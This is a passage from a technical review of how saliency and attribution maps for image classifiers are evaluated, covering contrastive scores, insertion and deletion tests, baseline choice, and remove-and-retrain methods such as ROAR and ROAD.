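Both arguments are exact only when the last layer averages the feature maps. The Finer-CAM experiments used a CLIP encoder that was a vision transformer. Vision transformers usually make their predictions from a single summary vector, so the weights there may not match exactly. Subtracting the gradients works at any layer.

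*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, describes Finer-CAM as a change from the plain question to the contrastive one. This description is better than the original paper's, which refers to a deficiency in Grad-CAM.

One way to avoid choosing is to show both effects. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) works with concepts, visual patterns extracted automatically from a network, and divides each concept's importance into its support for the target's logit and its suppression of the rival's. When a beagle was compared with an English foxhound, several important concepts strongly supported both. The sum of the two terms does not show this. A concept that adds 5 to the beagle logit and 4 to the foxhound logit gets the same total as one that adds 1 to the beagle logit and nothing to the foxhound logit, but the first concept matters far more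 to the beagle's lead over a goldfish.

### Contrastive areas under the curve

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify questions by breadth as well as by whether they are plain or contrastive. Either kind can concern a narrow class, as in "Why husky?", or a broad group, as in "Why dog?". The parts that a grosbeak shares with other birds are good evidence for "bird", so a map of the whole animal may be the right answer to "Why bird?". The test doesn't specify which question the map should answer.

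Some researchers argue that insertion and deletion tests address only questions about a single class, and that existing contrastive measures have their own faults. Contrastive AUC, for example, tracks whether the network stays more confident in class A than in class B during deletion. They say it relies on a threshold that assumes many pixels have a score of zero. Maps from transformers are often dense, so the test may mask only a small part of what they mark. The measure also multiplies the two classes' scores, so a rival class with a low initial probability can lower the result even when the map is good. Their description is not entirely consistent, because they treat low values as a penalty in the text but mark lower values as better in the results table.

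Their replacement, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, uses a difference:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

Here A is the predicted class, B is the runner-up from the same group, and $x_\alpha$ is the image after blacking out the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels that most favour B over A. A's lead over B should be large once the evidence for B is removed, so higher scores are better. The fraction runs from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, so the score does not measure the effect of blacking out only the first 5% of pixels, where Zhang and colleagues expect a fine detail to matter.

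Rankings were similar under the new score and deletion. On ImageNet with ResNet50, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, came first on both, followed by Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. But the methods produced contrastive maps for the new score, so the similar rankings do not show whether a method's plain map or its contrastive one would score better on deletion.

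The contrastive measures also disagree. CDROP, a variant of contrastive AUC that corrects for sparse maps, ranked the same leading method third. Elisha and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because the method's maps look focused. That reason relies on how plausible the maps look, which faithfulness tests were supposed to avoid.

### Part maps on the insertion test

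*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* reports insertion scores, which the Finer-CAM paper lacks, but for different methods. Its method, FG-VCE, starts with a misclassified photograph. It finds the location in the feature map that contributes most to the wrong prediction and replaces the features there with similar ones from correctly classified images. It repeats this until the prediction is right, then marks where the features changed. In one photograph of a cactus wren misclassified as a roadrunner, the head supported the wrong answer and the area around the feet supported the right one.

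The table gives insertion and deletion scores, in percent, for ResNet50 on CUB-200. CE (by Prabhushankar and colleagues), SCOUT and CCE are contrastive methods.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Compact Activation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 36.43 | 18.61 | 4.58 |
| CE | 37.18 | 17.92 | 4.59 |
| SCOUT | 33.78 | 13.01 | 5.88 |
| CCE | 40.47 | 11.14 | 7.85 |
| FG-VCE | 43.02 | 10.27 | 9.53 |

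All four contrastive methods beat Grad-CAM on deletion, and three also beat it on insertion. The insertion results would be surprising if insertion strongly favoured whole objects in general. Only SCOUT has the pattern expected from such a bias, a better deletion score and a worse insertion score than Grad-CAM.

These methods differ in much more than contrast, but the paper also makes a narrower comparison, with and without a module that separates each location's contribution from that of its neighbours. In a check of 50 explanations, maps made with the module covered fewer pixels. Insertion scores still improved for all four contrastive methods on both networks, for example from 40.47 to 41.39 for CCE on ResNet50. This shows that a map can lose area without losing insertion score, but not that smaller maps are better, because the module may also have improved the ranking.

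The Compact Activation Score in the last column rewards small maps explicitly:

$$\xi = C \times \frac{P_T}{P_A}$$

$P_T$ is the number of positions in the whole feature map, $P_A$ is the number where the saliency map is not zero, and $C$ is the saliency map's share of the total class activation. A map that covers a quarter of the positions and has 90% of the activation scores $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. Cutting it to an eighth of the positions with 80% of the activation raises the score to 6.4, even though the smaller map leaves out some of the evidence. The formula uses activations rather than predictions on masked images, so it measures compactness more than faithfulness. It also depends on the map having exact zeros, and a RISE map has hardly any.

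*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a larger gap in favour of discriminative detail. Its maps emphasise distinctive structures rather than covering the object evenly. On CUB-200 they reached a deletion score of 0.164, against 0.409 for the best class activation method, and they also scored better on insertion. Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the object's outline but had a deletion score of 0.426. But the new maps have a finer resolution than class activation maps, so the gap may be due as much to sharpness as to the choice of parts.

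Sharper maps do not always score better. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that its finely structured maps had worse deletion scores than most competitors on a set of medical images, although their insertion scores were competitive. The paper's explanation is that removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one connected blob, and it recommends its coarser variant to anyone who cares mainly about deletion. A map of several small, separate details could score worse on deletion for the same reason, even if it ranked those details correctly.

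### Evidence smaller than one step

Small details are an extreme problem in very large images. Danese and colleagues work with images up to 8,192 pixels wide, where the relevant evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the area. A 16-by-16 square, for example, contains 256 of the 67 million pixels. An ordinary deletion test that removes 1% at a time would remove about 671,000 pixels in its first step, so it would give the same result whether the map ranked those 256 pixels first or after 600,000 others.

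Their log-scale deletion test removes fractions that grow from $2^{-18}$ of the image to the whole of it, replacing the pixels with grey. In a picture 8,192 pixels wide, the smallest fraction is exactly 256 pixels. They rescale the score so that the intact image has a value of 1 and the fully grey image a value of 0, and they take the area over the logarithm of the fraction. With $s(q)$ for the rescaled score after removing a fraction $q$, this amounts to

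$$\frac{1}{18}\int_{-18}^{0} s(2^u)\,du$$

The removed area is on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of it counts equally. The first 0.01% of the pixels accounts for about a quarter of the result, and the first 5% for about three quarters. On a linear scale, they would account for 0.01% and 5%.

On Real-IAD's photographs of industrial defects, the paper's own method scored 0.737, RISE 0.793 and a random map 0.927. LIME scored 1.130, which is possible because masking can raise the network's score above its original value. On gigapixel tissue slides, Danese and colleagues instead removed between 0.1 and 10% of the top-ranked tissue patches.

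The logarithmic scale gives great weight to the first few pixels removed, which suits a tiny defect but is less informative for a bird that fills the frame. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a log scale starting at one pixel would give the first 5% of pixels removed about 72% of the weight. Finer-CAM's early advantage might then become visible in a deletion score. However, the test would still track only the target class's probability, so it could not distinguish a mask that makes the model classify a grosbeak as a Grandala from one that makes the bird unrecognisable.

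## One network, many baselines

A deletion or insertion score depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing pixels. If another baseline would reverse the order of two maps, a bad score for either may reflect the baseline more than the map. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Back to the Baseline* by scoring the same network's maps with many baselines.

### Eleven ways to hide a pixel

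Picard and colleagues used one network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and 11 baselines. For deletion, they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 validation images. For insertion, they used 14,000 explanations.

| Kind of baseline | What replaces a pixel |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, or a random colour |
| Noise | Uniform noise or normal noise |
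| Taken from the image | The image's own mean colour, pixels shuffled nearby, or pixels shuffled across the whole image |
| Altered frequencies | The image with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled |

Blur is not on the list, although it is the original baseline for insertion and Møller and colleagues still used it in October 2026. The insertion results therefore come from a version of the test that few papers use.

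Picard and colleagues also define both scores on the logit, so a part doesn't score higher for being discriminative. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how baselines affect a ranking of methods, but it can't show whether a map of the wing should score higher than a map of the body.

### Unstable deletion, steadier insertion

The deletion ranking changed so much between baselines that Picard and colleagues warn a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier. When they repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was slightly unstable too.

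In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues measured how much the rankings of attribution methods differ between baselines. They scored nine methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet images with black, white and two kinds of random baseline. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For pixel-by-pixel deletion, τ between two baselines sometimes fell below 0.2, so the rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs.

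When Stassin and colleagues deleted squares of 14 by 14 pixels instead, τ stayed above 0.85, which means at least about 92% of pairs were ranked in the same order. The instability therefore depends heavily on whether the test removes scattered pixels or whole patches, and two papers that both report "deletion" may differ on this.

### A linear model with two features

Picard and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental because it appears even in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. In their first proposition, the baseline is zero, and four methods produce the best possible deletion order: occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each input by its gradient. In the second, uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to each removed feature, and the best methods are supposed to be the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over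 noisy copies of the input. A corollary extends both results to insertion.

The closed forms explain the grouping. On a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weight $w_i$, whatever the input. Occlusion and gradient times input both return $x_i w_i$, and the other two methods rank the features in the same order.

A formula from Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, makes the propositions easy to check. Suppose that each feature contributes separately to the output, and let $d_j$ be the drop caused by replacing the feature that the test removes in place $j$. The sum of all the points on the deletion curve is then

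$$(n+1)\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} (n-j+1)\,d_j$$

Removing the first feature lowers $n$ points on the curve, while removing the last lowers only one, so the best deletion order starts with the feature whose removal causes the largest drop. In a linear model with baseline $x'$, the drop for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the order depends on the baseline as well as on the weight and the input.

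Two features with weights 1 and 3 and inputs 5 and 1 give an output of $5 + 3 = 8$. The table lists the three points on each deletion curve, followed by the area under the curve.

| What happens to a removed feature | First feature goes first | Second feature goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes zero | 8, 3, 0: area 3.5 | 8, 5, 0: area 4.5 |
| Falls by 1 | 8, 7, 4: area 6.5 | 8, 5, 4: area 5.5 |
| Rises by ½ | 8, 8.5, 10: area 8.75 | 8, 9.5, 10: area 9.25 |

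Setting each feature to zero makes the first more important, because it contributes 5 of the 8. Lowering both by the same amount makes the second more important, because its weight is larger.

The second proposition is wrong, as the last row shows. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average. The area is then smallest when the test starts with the smallest weight, so ranking by the plain gradient gives the worst order instead of the best. The proof of the first proposition omits a minus sign but still reaches the right conclusion. The proof of the second draws the same conclusion, which is wrong there because the plus sign in its sum is correct. The stated result would hold if the noise lowered the features on average. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected score.

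The experiments also replace a pixel with uniform noise, whereas the proposition adds the noise to it. Replacement gives an average drop of $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$, and ranking pixels by this drop matches neither the gradient's order nor that of gradient times input.

The tests still depend on the baseline, as the first two rows of the table show. On a linear model, occlusion always gives the best order if it uses the same baseline as the test. A method can therefore win because its designers and the testers happened to choose the same baseline, which was one suspected reason for RISE's good results in 2018.

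The two baselines don't contradict each other, because one shows what happens when a feature disappears and the other shows what happens when it shifts a little. Hama and colleagues call the choice of baseline a "policy" that should follow from the purpose of the study. They give the example of an image that differs from the original in only a few pixels but gets a different label. With that image as the baseline, deletion would correctly show that the prediction depends on few pixels, while insertion onto a blur might show, also correctly, that it depends on many.

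However, the linear model cannot explain the experiment's main result. It predicts that insertion depends on the baseline as much as deletion does, but this was not the case on the ResNet50.

### Where the insertion score accumulates

Picard and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution images. An insertion run starts from a pure baseline image, which is unlike anything in the training set. They propose that insertion gives the highest score to whichever map gets the network out of this state in the fewest steps. If the same maps do this for every baseline, the ranking will be stable without being a good measure of faithfulness.

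As evidence, Picard and colleagues compared the insertion and deletion curves. They took the part of each run in which the score reaches 80% of its final area, and measured how far the images in that part were from the network's training data. Most of these images were far out of distribution for insertion but still close to the training data for deletion. Picard and colleagues chose the 80% cut-off themselves, so it does not measure how much of the score is unreliable.

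Area accumulates fastest where a curve is high, which is when the picture is nearly intact. This happens at the start of deletion and the end of insertion, which partly explains the contrast. The same pattern appears in the ten-patch bird example, where the classifier does not react to strange images at all. For ranking A, which puts the wing first and then the body, deletion reaches 80% of its area after about 2.5 patches, and insertion after about 8.4. The location of the area is therefore weak evidence that strangeness drives the score.

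Which of two maps scores better depends on where their curves differ. In the ten-patch example, rankings A and B differ only at the first three steps of either test. At those steps, an insertion picture shows one to three of the ten patches, while a deletion picture shows seven to nine. Insertion therefore compares these two maps on mostly empty pictures, which supports Picard and colleagues. Hama and colleagues report a similar observation by Fel and others, that the first few pixels can strongly influence an insertion score.

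Picard and colleagues did not test the proposed mechanism. They did not check whether the methods that score best on insertion are the ones that make the image look familiar soonest.

### Would a strange start favour whole objects?

If their explanation is right, it could give whole-object maps an advantage unrelated to evidence. A complete bird on a plain background may look more like a training photograph than a wing, a patch of sky and half a foot. No experiment in the literature on baselines has tested this, so it is an inference.

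The closest evidence comes from *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024). They removed randomly chosen patches from photographs and measured the probability the network still gave to its original class. For the same removed area, this probability stayed higher when the patches were large than when they were small and scattered. This held for their three simple baselines: the mean colour, a single colour sampled from the picture, and pieces of another photograph. With these baselines, removing segments that followed the outlines of objects also lowered the probability less than removing squares, perhaps because the outline of the hole shows what was there.

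These results favour connected regions over scattered pixels. They are less helpful in choosing between a whole bird and its wing, because a wing is also a connected region. A map of the wing would score worse only if the pixels it ranked next were scattered elsewhere, whereas a map of the whole bird would keep adding pixels to the same shape.

Changing the baseline is one way to test why whole-object maps score well on insertion. When Blücher and colleagues filled the holes from the surrounding image, large patches became more disruptive than small ones, the reverse of the pattern with simple baselines. With such a filling, the advantage of whole-object maps should shrink if it comes from looking less strange, but much of it should remain if it comes from shared evidence, as in the ten-patch example.

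Deletion may have the opposite bias. If scattered holes disturb a network more than one large hole does, a map that scatters its top pixels will lower the probability quickly whether or not those pixels mattered. Stassin and colleagues write that gradient methods, whose maps are sparse and speckled, usually outperform the others on faithfulness measures. Blücher and colleagues found that a random order outperformed established methods when the baseline was very disruptive. But *SVD-Fusion CAM* reported the reverse on medical images. The direction of the bias probably depends on the network and the baseline.

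### Outputs that the training data did not shape

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual objection to masking, that confidence may fall because the masked input is strange, is too weak. For one particular trained model, replacing the features changed the output, and the cause is unambiguous. A model trained on such inputs might have given a different output, but it would be a different model.

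Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the training set, the data place little constraint on the output. The random starting weights and the training settings then have more influence. They call explanations that rely on such inputs "socially misaligned", and they apply the same argument to the scores that grade explanations.

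Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A masking test measures the word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every score then depends on the model's output for that placeholder, which no training example influenced.

The proposed remedy is to include masked inputs in training. Each text also appears in a second copy that has the same label but at least half of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text datasets. In a separate test, it raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points.

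Hase and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the selected words are removed, for the best selections that a random search could find. These scores were up to 24 points worse on the retrained models. The researchers suggest that strange inputs make good scores easier to get, because a search can more easily find some subset of words that drives the confidence to one or zero.

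The ranking of the methods could change too. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME ranked seventh of eight on sufficiency with the ordinary models and fourth with the retrained ones, although its margin over fifth place was small. This change doesn't prove that the lower rank was an artefact, because retraining also changes the model that LIME explains. All the experiments use text, so the size of the effect on images is unknown.

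The argument carries over easily. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images containing only the baseline, which is how an insertion run begins and a deletion run ends. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted a class, though it had no labelled examples of noise or plain colour to learn those answers from.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in the pixels it replaces while keeping the image within the range of images the network was trained on. They measure removal by how far the logits shrink as the baseline replaces more of the image.

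Picard and colleagues measure strangeness with the nearest-neighbour method from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). The network turns each training image into a feature vector, and the strangeness of a new image is the distance from its vector to the nearest of these. The original method uses the $k$-th nearest neighbour, and Picard and colleagues set $k$ to 1. An advantage of this measure is that it compares images as the network represents them, which may differ greatly from how they compare pixel by pixel.

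None of the 11 baselines did well at both removing information and keeping the image close to the training data. The more information a baseline removed, the further it pushed the image from that data. Filling the holes with a generative model may not avoid this trade-off. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the deleted snow with more snow, so the information is still there.

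They conclude that a baseline should depend on the network and not on the image. A grey patch looks empty to a person, but a network may respond to it as a feature. Their own baseline is a picture for which the activations just before the last layer are as close to zero as possible. The search keeps the average strength $r$ of each spatial frequency in the dataset and changes only the phases $\varphi$:

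$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into an image. Keeping the natural frequency amplitudes makes the result look less artificial. If the search succeeds completely, the last layer's input is all zeros, so the logits equal that layer's biases. The resulting images varied greatly across nine networks, which supports the claim that no single image is empty for all of them.

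This baseline gave a better trade-off than the other 11, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. But the two measures favour it almost automatically. A network with no activity in its second-last layer has small logits unless its constants are large, so removal is nearly guaranteed. Picard and colleagues also note that the distance from a vector of zeros to its nearest neighbour is the length of the shortest training vector. The baseline picture is therefore close to the training photograph that activated that layer least, but not necessarily similar to photographs in general.

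The same remark implies that they did not scale the vectors to unit length, although the original nearest-neighbour method does. A vector of zeros can't be scaled to unit length, so the original measure would be undefined for a perfect version of the new baseline.

The larger gap is that the new baseline is not among those used for the rankings. Picard and colleagues show that it does better on two desirable properties, but not that it ranks attribution methods more correctly. They also acknowledge that the search may stop at a poor solution. Because every network gets its own baseline, comparing scores between networks becomes even harder.

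### Insertion minus deletion

Another response is to keep the ordinary baselines and combine the two tests. *Poly-CAM* (2022) proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and Samek and colleagues had used a similar difference in 2015. Blücher and colleagues call this difference symmetric relevance gain and explain why it should help.

Let $R$ be the average score of a random order with a given baseline. With the same baseline for both tests,

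$$\text{Ins} - \text{Del} = (\text{Ins} - R) + (R - \text{Del})$$

The first bracket can't exceed $1-R$ and the second can't exceed $R$. If a baseline is so disruptive that a random order averages 0.1, even a perfect map can improve on that by at most 0.1 in deletion, but by up to 0.9 in insertion. With a gentle baseline, deletion has more room for improvement than insertion. The combined score has a range of 1 in either case.

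Their experiments fit this account. They built 40 versions of the test from five baselines, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet50 networks, and ran each on 100 ImageNet images. The higher $R$ was, the more the attribution methods differed on deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and the less they differed on insertion (−0.92). The baseline affected $R$ more than patch size, patch shape or network did.

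Across the 40 versions, deletion produced 17 different rankings and the insertion-type test produced 23. The combined score produced seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance between versions was 0.011 on deletion, 0.013 on the insertion-type test and 0.0005 on the combined score.

The limits on each test may also explain more simply why insertion was steady in *Back to the Baseline*. Noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies are disruptive, so $R$ was probably low. Deletion scores would then have varied little between methods, and small differences would have decided the ranking, while insertion scores could vary much more. This explanation does not assume that maps pull the network out of a strange state. However, neither team tested it on those data, and scores based on logits do not have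 the same fixed limits.

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a method gains from using the same baseline as the test. They computed Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of visible patches. These scored 0.47 on the combined measure when the baselines matched and 0.40 with the worst mismatch they tried. The best method of any other kind scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked first on that network even when the baselines differed.

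When Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, the ranking still changed with the baseline. In their appendix they call the combined score as unstable as the separate tests, but in the main text they say only that the problem is not entirely solved. They attribute the earlier success to a lack of baselines that remove much information. This explanation is only partly convincing, because one of the five earlier baselines, pieces of another photograph, made the network's confidence fall steeply. Near ties are also more likely among 12 methods than among the seven entries in the earlier comparison, one of which was a random order. Counting changed rankings can't separate these causes.

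Even a perfectly stable combined score would obscure the difference between sufficient and indispensable evidence. Hama and colleagues show that insertion and deletion have the same best order when features contribute separately, which they don't in networks with redundant evidence. In the earlier example, either the head or the wing was enough for the prediction. A map that ranked one first and the other last scored the same on both tests, so its combined score was zero, no better than a random map's expected score.

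## Removing parts without making strange images

Several teams have trained networks on masked photographs, much as Hase and colleagues did with text. Others have looked for ways to fill the removed area that a network can't easily detect, or have drawn artificial birds whose wings can be removed without leaving a hole.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and ROAR replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images, which falls sharply if the ranking is good.

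They tested 18 variants of gradient-based methods with ResNet50 on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photos. They compared these with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

The random ranking gave the strongest argument for retraining. With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ImageNet network classified 0.5% of images correctly, while a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

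Plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than the random ranking after retraining, and often did worse. VarGrad, which takes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares, did far better than random on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods "appear to remove whole objects", whereas the others remove pixels scattered over the image. They left the explanation to future work.

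One explanation is that a retrained network can use any evidence left in the images. Suppose the original network recognises a grosbeak by its wing, although the beak would have worked as well. A map that highlights only the wing is then faithful. But a new network trained on images with the wing removed can learn to use the beak, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. A map that highlights the whole bird gets a good score because both parts are removed. This advantage comes from redundancy in the photographs, whether or not the original network used it.

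The advantage reverses if the wing is the only difference between two species. Removing the wing from every bird leaves the new network no better than chance at telling them apart, while removing the shared body does not reduce its accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant, and Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to cause a sudden drop as more pixels are removed. This argument supports good scores better than bad ones, because the drop may come only after the test has removed many pixels the original network ignored. As *GANMEX* (2020) argues, ROAR indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than whether it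 finds those of a particular model.

ROAR may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, where Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. A 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias". But a smooth map need not cover the whole object.

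Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, a retrained counterpart of insertion, in which they kept the top pixels and retrained. All the methods scored within a narrow range, so the test barely distinguished between them. The two tests together needed 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs.

### The outline gives the class away

Retraining can also distort the score. If a map covers an object exactly, masking that region leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and the new network can learn to classify the image from the hole's shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) works out how large this distortion can be.

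They use mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. The image and the mask together hold a certain amount of information about the class. Counting the image first and then what the mask adds must give the same total as counting the mask first, so

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

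The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask's shape, and the last term subtracts the part of it that the filled image hides. A plain grey filling hides none of this information, so all of $I(C;M)$ is counted.

In a dataset split equally between birds and cars, with backgrounds that don't indicate the class, identifying the class takes one bit of information. If a saliency map covers each object exactly and the test paints that area grey, no useful pixel value is left, but the outline of the grey area still supplies the whole bit. A retrained network can therefore classify every image correctly, which gives the map the worst possible ROAR score.

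If the grosbeak and the Grandala have the same outline, removing the whole bird leaves a hole that doesn't help to identify the species, and accuracy falls to chance. But if a method marks only parts, such as the wing on every grosbeak and the head on every Grandala, the position of the hole identifies the species. *GANMEX* risks this when it runs ROAR on pairs of classes, because it removes the pixels that favour each image's own class over the other, so the mask depends on the label.

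The direction of the effect depends on the test:

| Test | What the outline does | Score of a map shaped like the object |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The original network may recognise the hole | Worse |
| ROAR | A new network can learn to read the hole | Worse |
| Insertion | The shape of the cut-out may add evidence | Better |
| Keep and retrain | A new network can learn to read the cut-out | Better |

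The effect is less certain for insertion and deletion, which don't retrain the network, because the original network wasn't trained on images with holes. It might classify the outline as something else, such as a balloon, which would improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score. But if it does recognise the shape, the leak helps whole-object maps on insertion and hurts them on deletion.

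To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. All eight methods they tried were based on gradients, so the leak does not require a mask that neatly outlines the object.

The leak could explain why so many methods did worse than random in ROAR, because a random mask reveals nothing about the class. It also fits an odd result on CIFAR-10. Under a plain filling, smoothed integrated gradients ranked last of four variants when the test removed the most relevant pixels first, but best when it removed the least relevant first. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a map when the most relevant pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant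 are.

### Filling the hole from its edges

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Noisy linear imputation replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the equations for these averages form a system that a computer can solve quickly. A little random noise keeps a network from detecting the exact averages. The RemOve And Debias (ROAD) test uses this method without retraining the network.

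The filling made the tests agree much better. The rank correlation of the eight methods between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without. The smoothed integrated gradients now came first of the four variants in both orders. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with their correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.84 for most relevant first and from 0.09 to 0.94 for least relevant first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Without it, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

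Agreement between the two orders does not prove accuracy. The orders can differ for good reason when evidence is redundant, and Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

The test of whether ROAD's filling hides the mask used a network trained to spot filled pixels, but those pixels were scattered at random. A scattered pixel blends in easily because its neighbours are intact, so the test doesn't show whether the filling can hide the removal of a whole object. If a map removes a whole bird, the equations spread the colours at the edge across the hole and leave a smooth, bird-shaped patch, which a network could probably still detect. The filling also restores scattered pixels better than connected regions, so removing the pixels picked by a speckled map should have less effect. That may be why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD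 as well.

### Networks that can ignore a gap

How parts can be removed also depends on the network's architecture. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. An experimenter can therefore leave some of the tokens out. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared leaving out tokens with blacking out the same 16 by 16 pixel patches for a ResNet50.

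As patches turned black, the ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resembled. Once a quarter of the image was masked, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. The transformer's original prediction lasted longer and, when it changed, usually shifted to a related class.

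Jain and colleagues then ran a short deletion test on a ResNet50 and a transformer. For each network, they used four sets of maps from LIME: the network's own, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. All four changed the ResNet50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't separate real maps from random ones. The transformer's predictions changed fastest with its own maps and next fastest with those of the identical transformer, while the random maps had little effect.

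Training the ResNet50 with half of its patches randomly blacked out fixed the problem and took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The transformer hardly needed this training. When tokens are left out, the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the removed area, but training only on complete images does not teach a transformer to use these gaps.

### One patch at a time

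Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, change the training as little as possible. They divide the image into 16 patches and remove only one at a time. Their in-domain single-deletion score is

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_n(m)\big\rangle_m,\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{-m})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

where $A_n(m)$ is the total saliency in patch $m$ of image $n$, $x_n^{-m}$ is the image without that patch, $f$ is the target logit and $r$ is the rank correlation over the patches. A score of 1 means that the map ranks the patches exactly as their removal does.

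One approach is to fine-tune the network before the test on images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that the test images resemble those it has trained on. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position is independent of the class, so $I(C;M)=0$ and the mask leaks no class information. The maps from every attribution method explain the same fine-tuned network that is used in the test, which removes much of the objection to ROAR.

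Fine-tuning a ResNet50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on intact images from 76.1 to 76.9%. Its accuracy on images with the most damaging patch removed rose from 41.9 to 54.0%. The fine-tuned network was only slightly different from the original. Their target probabilities differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet50 and a VGG16.

The rankings were much steadier than those of ordinary deletion. They correlated with the standard ranking at 0.96 when a blurred filling replaced the zeros, and at 0.99 when a random filling did.

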